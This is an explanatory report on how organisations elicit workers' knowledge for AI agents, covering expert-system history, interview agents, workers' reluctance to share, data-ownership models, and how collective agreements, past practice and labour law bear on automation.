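In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules to problems such as choosing an antibiotic or configuring a computer order. Programmers known as knowledge engineers wrote many of these rules by interviewing experts, often over months. A rule for invoices might be that if the supplier is preferred and the price difference is under EUR 250, the clerk accepts the difference.

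In 1986, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in American laboratories that built these systems. She reports in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) that the engineers spoke of knowledge as a substance they had to extract from the expert's head, and that they wanted explicit, general rules that one person could state. They usually trusted experts' descriptions of their own work and seldom watched them do it. They also tended to build a system around a single expert, which spared them from dealing with disagreements between experts.

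Forsythe said the engineers "deleted" the rest, including know-how that people use without noticing and the colleagues and local customs they rely on. A doctor's rule for prescribing a drug, for example, may depend on a nurse who will call if the patient gets worse. If the doctor never thinks to mention the nurse, the program will recommend the drug on wards where nobody would call. Forsythe thought such deletions helped explain why expert systems failed badly on cases just outside their rules.

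The engineers took this narrow view because their programs could run only explicit rules. They couldn't use a story about a difficult patient until somebody turned it into a rule. A language model can use the story as it is, but developers may still not ask for it. *What Makes An Expert?*, a 2024 review of 112 machine-learning publications that mention experts, found that many did not define expertise. Developers rarely sought knowledge outside formal education and professional certification, and they mostly used experts for textbook knowledge, for example by having them label data. A clerk who learned invoice matching on the job would probably not count as an expert by this standard.

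Asking more people does not guarantee that the system will reflect their accounts. *New Bottles, Old Wine* (Forsythe, 1996) describes a project to build a computer system that would explain migraine to patients. The team wanted to give patients more power and studied both patients and doctors, but the prototype still mostly reflected the doctors' view of what patients should know.

### When a language model asks the questions

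Language models can now conduct interviews themselves. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that documents a company's data tables by questioning employees, who may know what an obscure column means. The agent asks an employee a question and uses the answer to rewrite its description of the table. It then scores the description from 0 to 10, lists the gaps and decides whether to ask another question or try someone else. It starts with junior staff to avoid burdening their managers. If an employee names a colleague who probably knows more, the agent goes to that colleague next.

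The researchers ran the agent 864 times in simulated companies of 20 to 200 employees, all played by a language model. One employee in each company started out knowing the whole table, and pieces of it spread to others the way a disease spreads through a population. In the 200-employee companies, the agent made an average of 36 contacts and reached the fully informed employee in only 14% of runs. It usually had to combine partial answers from several employees.

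Zuin and colleagues report that the agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of runs, meaning its final description mentioned every column. This standard is easy to meet, because the agent knew the column names from the start. Another language model compared the descriptions with the originals and gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence.

The simulated employees had job titles and personalities but, unlike real workers, no reason to withhold knowledge to protect their jobs. Most of what they knew, such as a column's meaning and data type, was undocumented but easy to put into words, so it was hardly tacit in Polanyi's sense. The study is reasonable evidence that an agent can find its way through an organization and piece together scattered facts, but not that it can learn what a skilled worker cannot explain or prefers to keep quiet. Zuin and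 colleagues have begun using the system with real employees at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work. They report better documentation as a preliminary result but give no figures.

### Two projects at a fashion company

Human developers have more trouble getting interviews than a simulated agent does. Vendraminelli, Narayanan and Karunakaran (2024), in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, followed a team of AI developers for four years at a large fashion company, called Weave in the paper. The developers belonged to a separate unit and could not order anyone outside it to talk to them. The team succeeded on one project and failed on another that began about a year later.

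The successful project concerned allocation, which meant deciding how much of each of about 5,000 products to send to some 180 stores each week. Ten allocators did this work under one manager, who told them to offer the developers times for interviews. Allocation was the main part of their job, so they cared about the new tool and kept asking about its progress. They also largely agreed with one another. They said the software's sales forecasts were poor and that they overrode the forecasts when they knew better. The developers built a better forecasting tool, and the allocators soon adopted it.

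The other project was a tool to help stores schedule their staff. The developers started with the retail finance managers, who worked in the same office and suspected that some store managers were simply bad at scheduling. The developers then chose nine store managers to meet, but they had to go through regional and district managers to reach each one, and they met only five. Scheduling was a small part of a store manager's day. At one store in Los Angeles, the visitors waited almost half an hour and then saw only an assistant manager.

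The developers eventually heard three accounts of good scheduling. Finance managers wanted to keep payroll low relative to sales, and had commissioned a spreadsheet that capped each store's hours. District managers wanted staff to be there when customers were, so they paid attention to factors such as events at the mall. Store managers wanted to keep their most experienced salespeople happy, because those salespeople helped run the store. They gave them 40 hours a week, though the contracts allowed as few as 30, and cut other workers' hours instead. Some store managers treated the spreadsheet as a formality. One had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the spreadsheet allowed 1,814, and another adjusted the numbers she entered until it produced the required result.

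The developers briefly considered building the store managers' concern into the tool but dropped the idea because they expected the finance and district managers to reject it. Under pressure to finish, they adopted the finance team's goal, largely because that team had given them the most advice. The tool had no noticeable effect on the stores, and executives stopped the project and bought another company's product.

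The developers therefore knew the store managers' account but left it out. They favored the finance managers' account partly because the finance managers sat nearby and had time to talk. None of the three accounts came from the salespeople whose hours the store managers cut first.

Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the different outcomes by the structure of the work. Allocators had sole control of a task that was central to their job, and they all did it in much the same way, while none of this was true of scheduling. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two projects that also differed in other ways. Ten people are easier to interview than 180, and better forecasts did not threaten anyone's hours. An AI interviewer could have questioned all the store managers, but the developers would still have had to choose between them and the finance team.

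One allocator told the developers that the company would no longer need allocators if its sales forecasts were perfect. The allocators then helped improve the forecasts. They may have been confident that no forecast would ever be perfect, but other workers in their position might have kept quiet.

### What happens to an answer

Experts have long been reluctant to share what they know. They may hide or obscure it if they fear losing power or being replaced, according to Vendraminelli and colleagues, who cite Forsythe's work among other studies. AI makes this fear more reasonable, because the organization can keep using an answer long after the person who gave it has left.

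*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support worker who rejects an AI assistant's reply and grants the customer an approved exception for hardship. The software logs both replies. A quality team turns the worker's version into a model answer, which the assistant can look up in similar cases. Developers may also use the pair of replies to train an add-on to the language model, and later build the add-on into a new assistant. Each step makes it harder to identify the worker's contribution or remove it. If she leaves, she keeps her skill but loses access to the assistant she helped improve.

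The example is hypothetical, though each step uses a common technique. It also shows why workers may find it hard to withhold what they know. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that people who work through an assistant teach it whenever they correct it, so they may have to give up the tool to keep their knowledge to themselves.

### What 1,039 workers said they would share

Cullen and colleagues tested whether workers become less willing to share once they understand this. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys. Everyone watched a two-minute video about AI at work. About half, chosen at random, saw a version explaining that employers can use recordings of calls, screens and keystrokes to train AI systems to do the same work. The rest saw a version that described similar AI abilities but did not mention workers'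 data.

The table shows how many people were unwilling to share different things with their employer. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

| What the worker would share | Unwilling without the explanation | Increase with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstration of skills | 12.2% | 2.5 points | 0.24 |
| Detailed documentation of work | 9.7% | 4.3 points | 0.03 |
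| Data from additional monitoring | 19.5% | 4.7 points | 0.07 |
| Work-related messages on private accounts | 18.2% | 5.7 points | 0.08 |
| Personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 6.1 points | 0.06 |

Averaged over the five items, unwillingness rose from 12.8% to 17.2%, an increase of about a third. This average increase is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but among the individual items only the result for documentation is. The researchers also asked how people would behave if their employer monitored them. With the explanation, they were slightly more likely to say that they would slow down or avoid official systems, but the combined effect could easily be due to chance.

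These answers describe intentions. For a test closer to real behavior, the researchers asked participants, who earned money from surveys, for permission to use their answers to develop an AI system that takes surveys. About 95% of those who had not seen the explanation agreed, as did about 92% of those who had.

*The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the March 2026 version of the paper, describes a newer experiment in which 971 Prolific participants could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. Of those who had watched the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. This is better evidence that people will act on the concern, though a survey taker has much less at stake than someone protecting a career.

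The 2025 sample also provides little information about frontline work, because the most common occupations were in management and computing, and 72% of participants managed other people.

### Who gains when workers own their data

Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what happens when a firm can train AI on its workers' knowledge. In the model, a worker's wage is a share of the difference between what the firm produces with her and what it could produce without her. If an AI system can do part of her job, the firm loses less by letting her go, and her wage falls.

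In an example with invented numbers, three equally skilled workers each produce 10 a year for two years, and each is paid half of what she adds to the firm's output. The firm can train an AI system on the first year's work, and in the second year the system can produce 6 in any job left empty. Because the system copies the best worker and all three are equally skilled, data from one of them is as good as data from all three.

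Without AI, each worker earns 5 a year. If the firm owns the data and the workers do not know what it is for, they still earn 5 in the first year. But in the second year the firm could get 6 without any one of them, so each worker adds only 4 and earns 2.

Once the workers understand this, they may hold back. Suppose each can hide half of her knowledge in the first year by producing 5 instead of 10. The firm expects this and pays her 2.5. The AI system can then produce only 3, so each worker makes a difference of 7 in the second year and earns 3.5. Her total is 6, even less than the 7 she would have earned if everyone had shared. But she cannot raise it by sharing on her own, because the firm cannot see how much she is hiding and so cannot pay her more for sharing, while the better AI system would cut her second-year wage to 2. The firm's profit is also lower than it would be without AI.

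Under individual ownership, the firm needs a worker's agreement to use her data in the second year, but she has little bargaining power because her two colleagues' data can train an equally good system. The firm can still get 6 without her, so it pays her 2 for her work and data together. Each worker who sells her data weakens the others' position. Even if a worker received the whole difference she made instead of half, she would earn only 4 in the second year, compared with 10 without AI.

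Under collective ownership, the three bargain together. If they reach no agreement, the firm has neither workers nor data and produces nothing. Each worker therefore earns 5 again.

| Arrangement | Wage, year 1 | Wage, year 2 | Each worker's total | Firm's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Firm owns the data, workers unaware | 5 | 2 | 7 | 39 |
| Firm owns the data, workers hold back | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 27 |
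| Each worker owns her data | 5 | 2 | 7 | 39 |
| Workers own the data together | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

Here, collective ownership gives the same result as having no AI, because the system is worse than every worker and adds nothing to output. If the system could produce 12, each worker would earn 6 in the second year under collective ownership and nothing under individual ownership. In the model, workers as a group gain from collective ownership only if the AI system outperforms at least the weakest of them.

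Most workers in the survey preferred individual ownership, which does worse in the model than collective ownership. The researchers asked only workers who had seen the explanation. In the draft, support for individual ownership is about 70% in one place and 64% in another, and support for collective ownership is 46%.

### How far to trust the model

The warning about individual sale depends on workers having similar knowledge. Suppose in the example only one worker's data is useful, perhaps because she alone handles hospital suppliers. If she refused to sell, the firm would have no AI system, so she would still earn 5 in the second year. If she sold, her colleagues would earn 2, because her data can partly replace them. A specialist may therefore gain from selling her data at her colleagues' expense.

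The model also assumes that workers have no other source of income. If another employer would pay 4, the firm could not keep anyone for 2. The protection from outside offers would weaken if other employers bought similar AI systems.

Another assumption is that nobody can make binding promises about the second year. In the example, the firm earns 30 without AI and 27 when workers hold back, so both sides would gain if it could credibly promise not to train on their data. Such promises are hard to believe when an employer leaves the recordings open to the whole company, as at Meta. Holding back may not work either, because one of the three workers gains nothing by hiding what she knows if the other two have already shared everything.

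The model's most important simplification for choosing sources is that it represents knowledge as a single quantity, so a contribution from any worker can only improve the AI system. At Weave, the store managers' knowledge contradicted the finance managers', and the developers could not add the two together. Workers who own data jointly may also disagree. Cullen and colleagues expect friction between more and less skilled members of a union, and store managers would have even more to disagree about with the salespeople whose hours they cut.

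The model is therefore most useful as a warning that getting each worker's consent separately may not protect any of them. The survey measured willingness to share, not what happened to wages, so it does not test this.

### Sharing with a colleague or with an AI system

The survey experiment compared workers who knew about AI training with workers who had not been reminded of it. Song and colleagues instead varied who would receive the knowledge. Their 61 participants worked in management, sales, human resources or marketing, and each handled a realistic case from their own field. In the sales task, a customer wanted a discount above the participant's approval limit. In the human resources task, an employee complained about a manager but asked to keep the complaint off the record.

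Participants wrote down what they would do and why. Two simulated coworkers, played by a language model, then asked them about the decision. The software turned all of this into a draft agent skill, which participants could correct. They made few changes, either because the draft was good or because they did not check it closely. Finally, they decided whether to let an organization reuse their material. The researchers had randomly assigned 31 people to decide about sharing with human professionals and 30 to decide about sharing with AI systems.

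Thirty of the 31 agreed to share with people, and 23 of the 30 agreed to share with AI. The p-value was 0.026, but it would have risen to about 0.053 if one of the seven who refused to share with AI had agreed. The participants were in a paid study and free to refuse, so the percentages may not carry over to a workplace where the employer asks.

Their reasons fit the explanation that Cullen and colleagues give. People in the AI group expected a greater loss of influence from their expertise, averaging 4.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.1 in the group sharing with humans. Five people in the AI group mentioned being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Some also doubted that an AI system could handle nuance. One participant liked giving coworkers advice but was "hesitant to share with AI tools."

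Among those who agreed to share with AI, 87% released their written reasoning and 65% released their conversations. The difference could be due to chance, and people who shared with humans showed a similar pattern. Participants said that conversations contained private remarks and were easy to take out of context. This is a problem for using chatbots to collect what documents leave out, because the most informative part of an interview may be the part people least want to release.

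Participants said they would be more willing to share with AI if they received credit and could later correct or withdraw their contributions. Some wanted their names on the material, while others wanted to stay anonymous.

A trial at a large consulting firm tests whether credit works in practice. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered the trial, *Creating AI Coworkers*, in July. The firm invited about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. In half the teams, employees can earn recognition, career advancement and intellectual property they may keep if they leave. The firm also tells some employees that it may combine similar agents and share the credit among their creators, and others that their agents will compete.

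The main outcome is whether employees sign up. They can also make signing up conditional on how many similar colleagues take part, which should show whether people share more readily once others have done so. The registry lists the trial as ongoing until July 2027, and no results are available yet. Cullen and Perez-Truglia expected only 10% to 20% of those invited to answer the survey, so even a clear result might be weak evidence about the employees who ignored the invitation.

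### Whose answers are missing

If people hold back because they could lose influence or work by sharing, those with the most to lose may be the least represented in what an agent learns. The agent would then learn mainly from people who feel secure, have time to talk or expect to benefit. None of these studies tests this directly by comparing how much people shared with how much they stood to lose. The allocators at Weave are a partial counterexample. They shared freely although their own judgment was at stake, but they also expected to use the tool themselves.

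Missing answers are easy to mistake for agreement. Suppose two clerks tell an interviewer that the approval limit is a formality, and a third declines to take part. She may be the one who handles disputes and knows what happens when a payment above the limit goes wrong. The agent would have only the two consistent interviews to learn from, and neither would show a problem.

An organization can make such gaps visible by recording how many people in each group it asked, how many answered and which topics people declined to discuss. The record should not name those who refused, or managers could use it against them. Interviewers can also ask people who decline what terms would change their minds. Individual employees may have little power to secure those terms, but a union can bargain on their behalf.

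## Learning from collective agreements and established custom

Besides setting pay and hours, a collective agreement between a union and an employer may specify whom a manager can assign to a job, how many people must staff it and when the company can discipline someone. Managers and union representatives both approve the agreement, whereas usually only managers approve a manual. An agent that schedules shifts or reports mistakes could follow the manual perfectly and still cause the company to break its agreement.

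### Who gets the work and who decides

Employers and unions choose labor arbitrators to settle disputes about their agreements. In *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, the arbitrator Richard Mittenthal (1961) discusses a clause under which seniority decides promotions and layoffs among workers of roughly equal skill and physical capacity. An agent that learned from performance records would have no reason to favor the worker with more years of service.

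Agreements can also set staffing requirements. The phone company Verizon's 2026 contract extension with the Communications Workers of America (CWA) requires the company to hire at least 500 new technicians in New York, according to CWA District 1's *2026 Contract Extension Between CWA and Verizon* (2026). A planning agent could study years of repair tickets without finding that number. Workers have ratified the extension, and CWA District 2-13's *2026 Verizon Extension Agreement Ratified* (2026) gives August 3, 2030, as the new end date of that district's contract.

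Most US collective agreements allow discipline only for "just cause" and set up a grievance procedure for workers who object. A typical procedure starts with a talk between the worker and the foreman, moves to higher levels of the union and management, and ends with an arbitrator. A log might show that a manager suspended someone, but not that an arbitrator later reversed the suspension.

### One clause as an instruction

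In August 2025, the American health-care company Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed on an article titled *AI and Technology* (2025). It requires Kaiser to tell the union, "per local practice," about any new AI technology it introduces "for monitoring productivity and/or performance." Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 employees ratified 52 agreements covering more than 61,000 people.

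Suppose Kaiser had an agent that helped managers introduce new software. A developer might turn the clause into the instruction "Before installing a new AI tool for monitoring staff, notify the union." To follow it, the agent would need several facts that are not in the clause.

| Wording | What the agent would need to know |
|---|---|
| "the union" | Which union represents the people at this site, and who receives its notices |
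| "per local practice" | How and how early managers at this site have usually given notice |
| "new" | Whether an update that adds monitoring to an old tool counts |
| "for monitoring" | Whether a tool counts if it has another purpose but also records how fast people work |

A developer could ask the labor relations staff at each site and add their answers. But the union might answer differently, and the clause leaves such disagreements to each local agreement's dispute procedure. Once the developer decides that updates are not "new," the agent will stop sending notices about them, and the union may not learn that there was anything to dispute. It would be safer for the agent to send doubtful cases to a named person, with the original clause attached.

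The instruction also leaves out the history of the bargaining. A drafting note in the article shows that the negotiators moved hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action to a list of topics that a joint task force may discuss. Without the note, the article would have nothing specific about AI in discipline, and an agent might take that as permission when the negotiators had left the subject for later talks.

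### The Steelworkers cases of 1960

The reference to local practice is not unusual, since American labor law has long accepted that part of an agreement may exist only as custom. The best-known statement of this idea comes from one of three cases that the United Steelworkers won in the Supreme Court on the same day in 1960.

Warrior and Gulf Navigation carried steel by barge and repaired its barges at a terminal in Alabama. Between 1956 and 1958, layoffs reduced the number of workers covered by its collective agreement from 42 to 23, partly because the company had given repair work to outside firms. Those firms hired some of the laid-off workers at lower wages and sent some of them to work on Warrior and Gulf's barges. The remaining workers filed a grievance. The company refused arbitration because the agreement excluded "matters which are strictly a function of management," and two lower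 courts sided with the company.

In *United Steelworkers of America v. Warrior and Gulf Navigation Company* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered arbitration of a dispute over contracting out work, without deciding whether the company could contract it out. Justice William Douglas described a collective agreement as a general code for many cases that its drafters could not foresee. He wrote that the agreement created a "common law" of a particular plant, and that the practices of the industry and the shop could fill the agreement's gaps. Even the negotiators might know many of these practices only "in hazy form."

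In the other two cases, the Court told judges to send such disputes to arbitration without weighing their merits, and to enforce an arbitrator's decision as long as it drew on the agreement. Arbitrators therefore mostly decide which customs bind an employer. An agent that has the full text of an agreement may lack rules that an arbitrator would enforce.

### When a custom becomes a past practice

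Not every habit qualifies as a past practice, which is the term for a custom that can affect the parties' rights. Mittenthal gives these tests:

- People respond to the same situation in the same way, clearly and consistently.
- They have done so repeatedly over a long period. One or two occasions are not enough, but no formula sets the number of years.
- Workers and supervisors both know of the conduct and regard it as the normal and correct way to handle the situation. Long silence can count as acceptance, but constant complaints usually rule it out.

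A practice also applies only in the circumstances that produced it. If night-shift workers divide tasks in a certain way because few people are around, the day shift cannot claim the same arrangement.

Arbitrators most often use past practice to interpret unclear wording. For example, an agreement may promise overtime pay for more than eight hours' work "in a day." Someone who works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday and from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Tuesday has worked ten hours within 24 but only eight on each calendar date. If the company has always paid overtime in such cases, that is good evidence that "day" in this agreement means a 24-hour period rather than a calendar date.

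Some practices bind an employer even though the agreement never mentions them. Arbitrators have stopped companies from ending free milk, paid lunch periods and time to wash up. They reasoned that negotiators knew of these benefits and expected them to continue. Shulman, who decided disputes between Ford and the United Auto Workers, doubted that employers and unions generally shared that expectation. He wanted evidence that they had agreed to the practice.

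Arbitrators are more reluctant to let custom override clear wording. Mittenthal would allow it only if the evidence showed that both sides had in effect agreed to change the contract. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2010), which represents employers, goes further and advises that no amount of past practice is likely to change clear language.

### What logs can prove about a custom

Proving a custom used to be hard because people remembered different things. Shulman complained that union witnesses recalled only the occasions when the work was done their way, while supervisors recalled the others. Mittenthal thought written records might be the best evidence, but companies seldom kept them for long. Software now keeps many such records for years, so an event log could show whether a supervisor had approved the same shift swap 300 times.

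The log would be strong evidence that a custom was followed consistently, but weak evidence that the parties accepted it. Alex Elson, a Chicago lawyer who responded to Mittenthal's paper, noted that unions often explained an unfavorable custom by their own weakness in earlier years or by workers' fear of filing grievances. Employers said that foremen had gone along with a custom without their superiors' knowledge. In each case, the log would show the same regular pattern as for a custom that everyone supported.

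An agent that learns from logs can also mistake the result of a rule for the rule. Mittenthal imagines a plant with two electrical crews, where overtime always goes to the crew already working on the job. Over the years, each crew happens to get about the same amount. An agent that learned from the totals might start dividing overtime equally, which was never the practice, and take hours from the crew entitled to them.

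### How employers limit or end a custom

Employers usually argue that they keep every right they have not given up in the agreement. Many agreements include a management-rights clause, which reserves decisions about matters such as production methods to the employer. A company that has moved materials by hand truck for decades can therefore install a conveyor belt, even though the truckers would rather keep their work. Shulman similarly held that some habits were only "present ways, not prescribed ways" of doing things, which managers had chosen for convenience and could change.

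An employer can also bargain for a zipper clause, under which the written agreement contains everything the two sides have settled. The Michigan corrections officers' union (MCO) warns in *Past Practice* that such a clause makes grievances based on custom harder to win.

Without such protection, an employer can end many unwritten practices by objecting to them while negotiating the next agreement. To keep a practice, the union then has to get it written into the agreement. Objecting doesn't end a custom that explains an unclear word, since the word would keep its established meaning until the two sides rewrote it.

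A practice may also lapse during an agreement if the reason for it disappears. Suppose crane operators near hot metal get extra breaks, and the company installs air-conditioning in one cab. The operator of that cab may lose the breaks if they were for the heat, but should keep them if they were for the concentration the job demands.

The steel industry wrote a stricter rule into its agreements. If five workers had always run a machine, the company could cut the crew when new equipment substantially reduced the work, but not merely because it had found idle time or realized its original estimate was wrong. Under such a clause, an employer could plausibly argue that an agent that takes over part of the crew's work is new technology. The employer's case would be weaker if the agent had only analyzed the logs and found that four people were enough.

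### When an agent keeps a custom or ends it

Mittenthal describes a plant that has always overlooked lateness of less than five minutes. When lateness becomes widespread, managers discipline a few people without warning. He doubts that they had just cause, because the company had always tolerated the same conduct. The managers could have enforced the rule after telling everyone that they would no longer overlook lateness.

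If the plant gave timekeeping to an agent that followed the manual, the agent would spend its first morning reporting everyone who was two minutes late. A manager who issued warnings from that list would repeat the mistake, perhaps without knowing that the old supervisor had ignored such lateness. The custom would end without an announcement because nobody had decided to end it.

An agent that learned from old attendance records would probably continue to ignore short delays. This avoids the immediate dispute, but it can turn one supervisor's leniency into a rule for the whole company. It may also create years of consistent records supporting a custom that managers never meant to accept. An arbitrator might discount those years, because acceptance requires supervisors to know about the conduct. But a company that could have checked its agent's decisions at any time may find it hard to argue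 that it didn't know.

Whether an agent learns from the manual or the logs can therefore affect workers' rights. Before an agent takes over a task, someone who knows the collective agreement should list the customs that affect the task, with the reason for each and the evidence that people accepted it. If the agent will depart from a custom, managers should negotiate or announce the change, whichever the agreement requires, before the agent starts work.

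### What agreements leave out

Negotiators often write vague clauses on purpose. John Hogan, an economist who also commented on Mittenthal's paper, pointed out that they may do this to avoid a strike or let one side save face, leaving a future arbitrator to decide the exact meaning. A language model asked to interpret such a clause will usually give a definite answer, even though the two sides may never have agreed on one.

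Other clauses come from outside the workplace. *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (Labor Heritage Foundation, October 2026) reported on an agreement for seven booksellers in Washington, D.C. Its AI clause says that AI may enhance their work but cannot replace or displace human labor. Staff at the national union supplied the wording. The clause may protect the booksellers well, but an agent could learn little from it about selling books.

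Agreements also omit most of the daily work. An agreement could specify who gets overtime in an accounts office without mentioning how to find the missing page of an invoice. The union also doesn't always know what happens in each department, or press every complaint it knows about. Elson observed that a union may leave an unfavorable custom alone because changing it would mean giving up something else.

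Some people who do the work have no say in the agreement. In the United States, it covers everyone the union represents, including those who have not joined, but non-members usually cannot vote on it. Supervisors and contractors' employees normally fall outside it. At Warrior and Gulf, some laid-off workers went on to repair the same barges for a contractor, at lower pay and without the protection of their old agreement.

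Most American workplaces have no collective agreement, since unions represent about one US employee in nine. An organization without a union still has customs that people rely on, but usually no arbitrator to enforce them. Its managers would have to learn these customs by asking and watching people, and workers would have less power to object if an agent ended one.

### Bargained rules on AI and work data

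Unions have begun to negotiate over AI and the data employers collect from work. Kresge (2025), in *Negotiating Tech*, reviewed more than 500 US contracts and collected provisions on workplace technology from over 175 of them. The inventory shows the range of clauses but not how common they are, because it is not a random sample.

Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38% of 1,634 union members surveyed in early 2025 said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Notice of new tools was the most common provision, and access to the collected data was the rarest. The share was 54.5% in the service employees' union SEIU but only 17.4% in AFSCME, which represents many public workers, according to the appendix. These figures reflect what members believe their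 contracts contain, and more than 40% were unsure.

Hollywood writers have some of the most specific rules on training data. Their 2023 agreement barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, but left open whether studios could train AI on scripts. Under the 2026 agreement, a studio must notify the Writers Guild of America (WGA) in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers, according to the WGA's summary (2026). Writers do not get a veto or a guaranteed share. The WGA announced ratification on April 24, 2026, and the agreement runs until May 1, 2030.

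The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified a four-year agreement in June 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the producers stated they do not intend to use a performer generated entirely by AI in a human role unless it would add "significant additional value." If the two sides cannot agree on such a use, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that these can exceed what a human actor would have earned. Anyone writing this rule into the instructions of an AI casting agent would have to decide what "significant" means before any arbitrator had done so.

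Public employees' unions have concentrated more on jobs and monitoring. A 2026 memorandum at Eastern Illinois University bars layoffs of union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI, according to a toolkit from the teachers' union AFT (2026). The word "direct" may make the ban hard to apply if the university introduces an agent one year and cuts a department's budget the next. AFSCME's *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026) suggests wording for future contracts that would require someone to verify any automated inference independently and forbid discipline based on the inference alone. It would also require employers to bargain before introducing or expanding electronic monitoring.

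Employers do not always accept such proposals. *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (Canadian HR Reporter, October 2026) described an arbitration ruling that showed employers resisting AI clauses. Phillips (2026) reports in *What We're Reading* that journalists at the American newspaper company McClatchy discovered that an AI tool had rewritten a colleague's article without his byline, and that their union made AI a central issue in its contract campaign.

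Few of these rules give workers joint control over the knowledge an employer takes from their work, the arrangement that Cullen and colleagues' economic model supported. Most provide for notice or discussion, or protect workers against one particular use.

### Works councils in Germany

German employees can have a say without a union contract through a works council, which the employees of a workplace elect whether or not they belong to a union. On some matters, German law only requires the employer to inform or consult the council. On others, the employer needs the council's agreement, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides cannot reach one.

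For AI, the most important provision is Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which concerns technical systems that monitor employees' behavior or performance. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), the CHRO Association's guide for employers, explains that courts apply it to any system capable of such monitoring. The employer's purpose does not matter, so a company that wanted to record clerks' screens to train an agent would normally need the works council's agreement, even if it promised never to use the recordings to evaluate anyone. Kaiser's clause, by contrast, covers tools that the company will use for monitoring.

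The law firm Covington's checklist *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (July 2026) lists further rights. The employer must inform the council while still planning an AI system and pay for expert advice the council needs to assess it. The employer also needs the council's agreement to AI-based principles for assessing staff or selecting them for dismissal. If the employer goes ahead without a required agreement, the council can ask a labor court to stop the system, and employees may not have to follow instructions based on it.

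These rights have limits. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labor Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, as Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* reports. The employees used private accounts, so the employer could not monitor them through the service. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the court also treated the company's guidelines as rules about how to do the work, which do not need the council's agreement. A regional court in Hesse held that a works council's right to agree on IT systems does not extend to data protection as such, as GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) reports.

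Covington expects changes to some of these rights. Germany's governing coalition wants employers to be able to introduce AI more quickly and has asked employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. The existing rights still applied in July 2026.

### The European duty to inform workers

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those for hiring, evaluating and monitoring workers, allocating tasks, and deciding on promotion or dismissal, according to DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026). An agent that only matches invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if it also used clerks' past performance to decide who gets the difficult invoices.

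The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that an amending regulation took effect on July 27, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moved the obligations for these systems to December 2, 2027. As of December 2026, Article 26(7) does not yet bind employers.

Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that employers in Spain must already give workers' representatives information about algorithms, and that those in Portugal must inform each affected worker. Under the European duty, employers will have to tell workers that the agent exists, and workers or their representatives can then ask what it learned and from whom. The duty will not give workers a veto or a right to see what the agent learned from their records.

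## Checking past practice before automating it

To decide whether a custom binds an employer, an arbitrator looks at whether workers and managers accepted it. But workers and managers may not represent the applicants, customers or members of the public whom the custom affects, and they can accept a custom that is unlawful. Before an agent learns how an organization works, someone should therefore look for contested practices, ways of working that some of the people affected consider unfair, unlawful or unsafe.

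### Four checks

A team can screen a practice before anyone writes a skill or prepares training data:

1. Compare outcomes across groups. Divide past cases by the people they affected, such as men and women or large and small suppliers, and compare cases that were otherwise alike.
2. Look for objections. Search complaints, grievances, lawsuits and tribunal decisions, and ask staff about worries they never put in writing.
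3. Ask who bears the cost when the practice goes wrong, and whether that person would notice.
4. Check the legal basis of the practice in the form the agent will carry out, which may differ from what staff do now.

Suppose a company wants an agent to decide which invoices to pay first. Its records show that clerks paid large suppliers after 30 days on average and small ones after 50. Small suppliers may send more incomplete invoices, so an analyst compares only invoices that were complete on arrival. The gap shrinks from 20 days to 12. The complaints folder holds only a few letters from small suppliers, probably because most will not quarrel with a customer they need. The delay costs them interest on their loans, while the company keeps its cash longer. Their contracts promise payment within 30 days, so an agent that learned from the records would keep breaking those contracts.

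Relying on only one check can mislead a team. A gap between groups may have a good reason, and people also complain about fair decisions. If a practice fails a check, the team should not automate it until someone with authority has decided whether the organization can justify it.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

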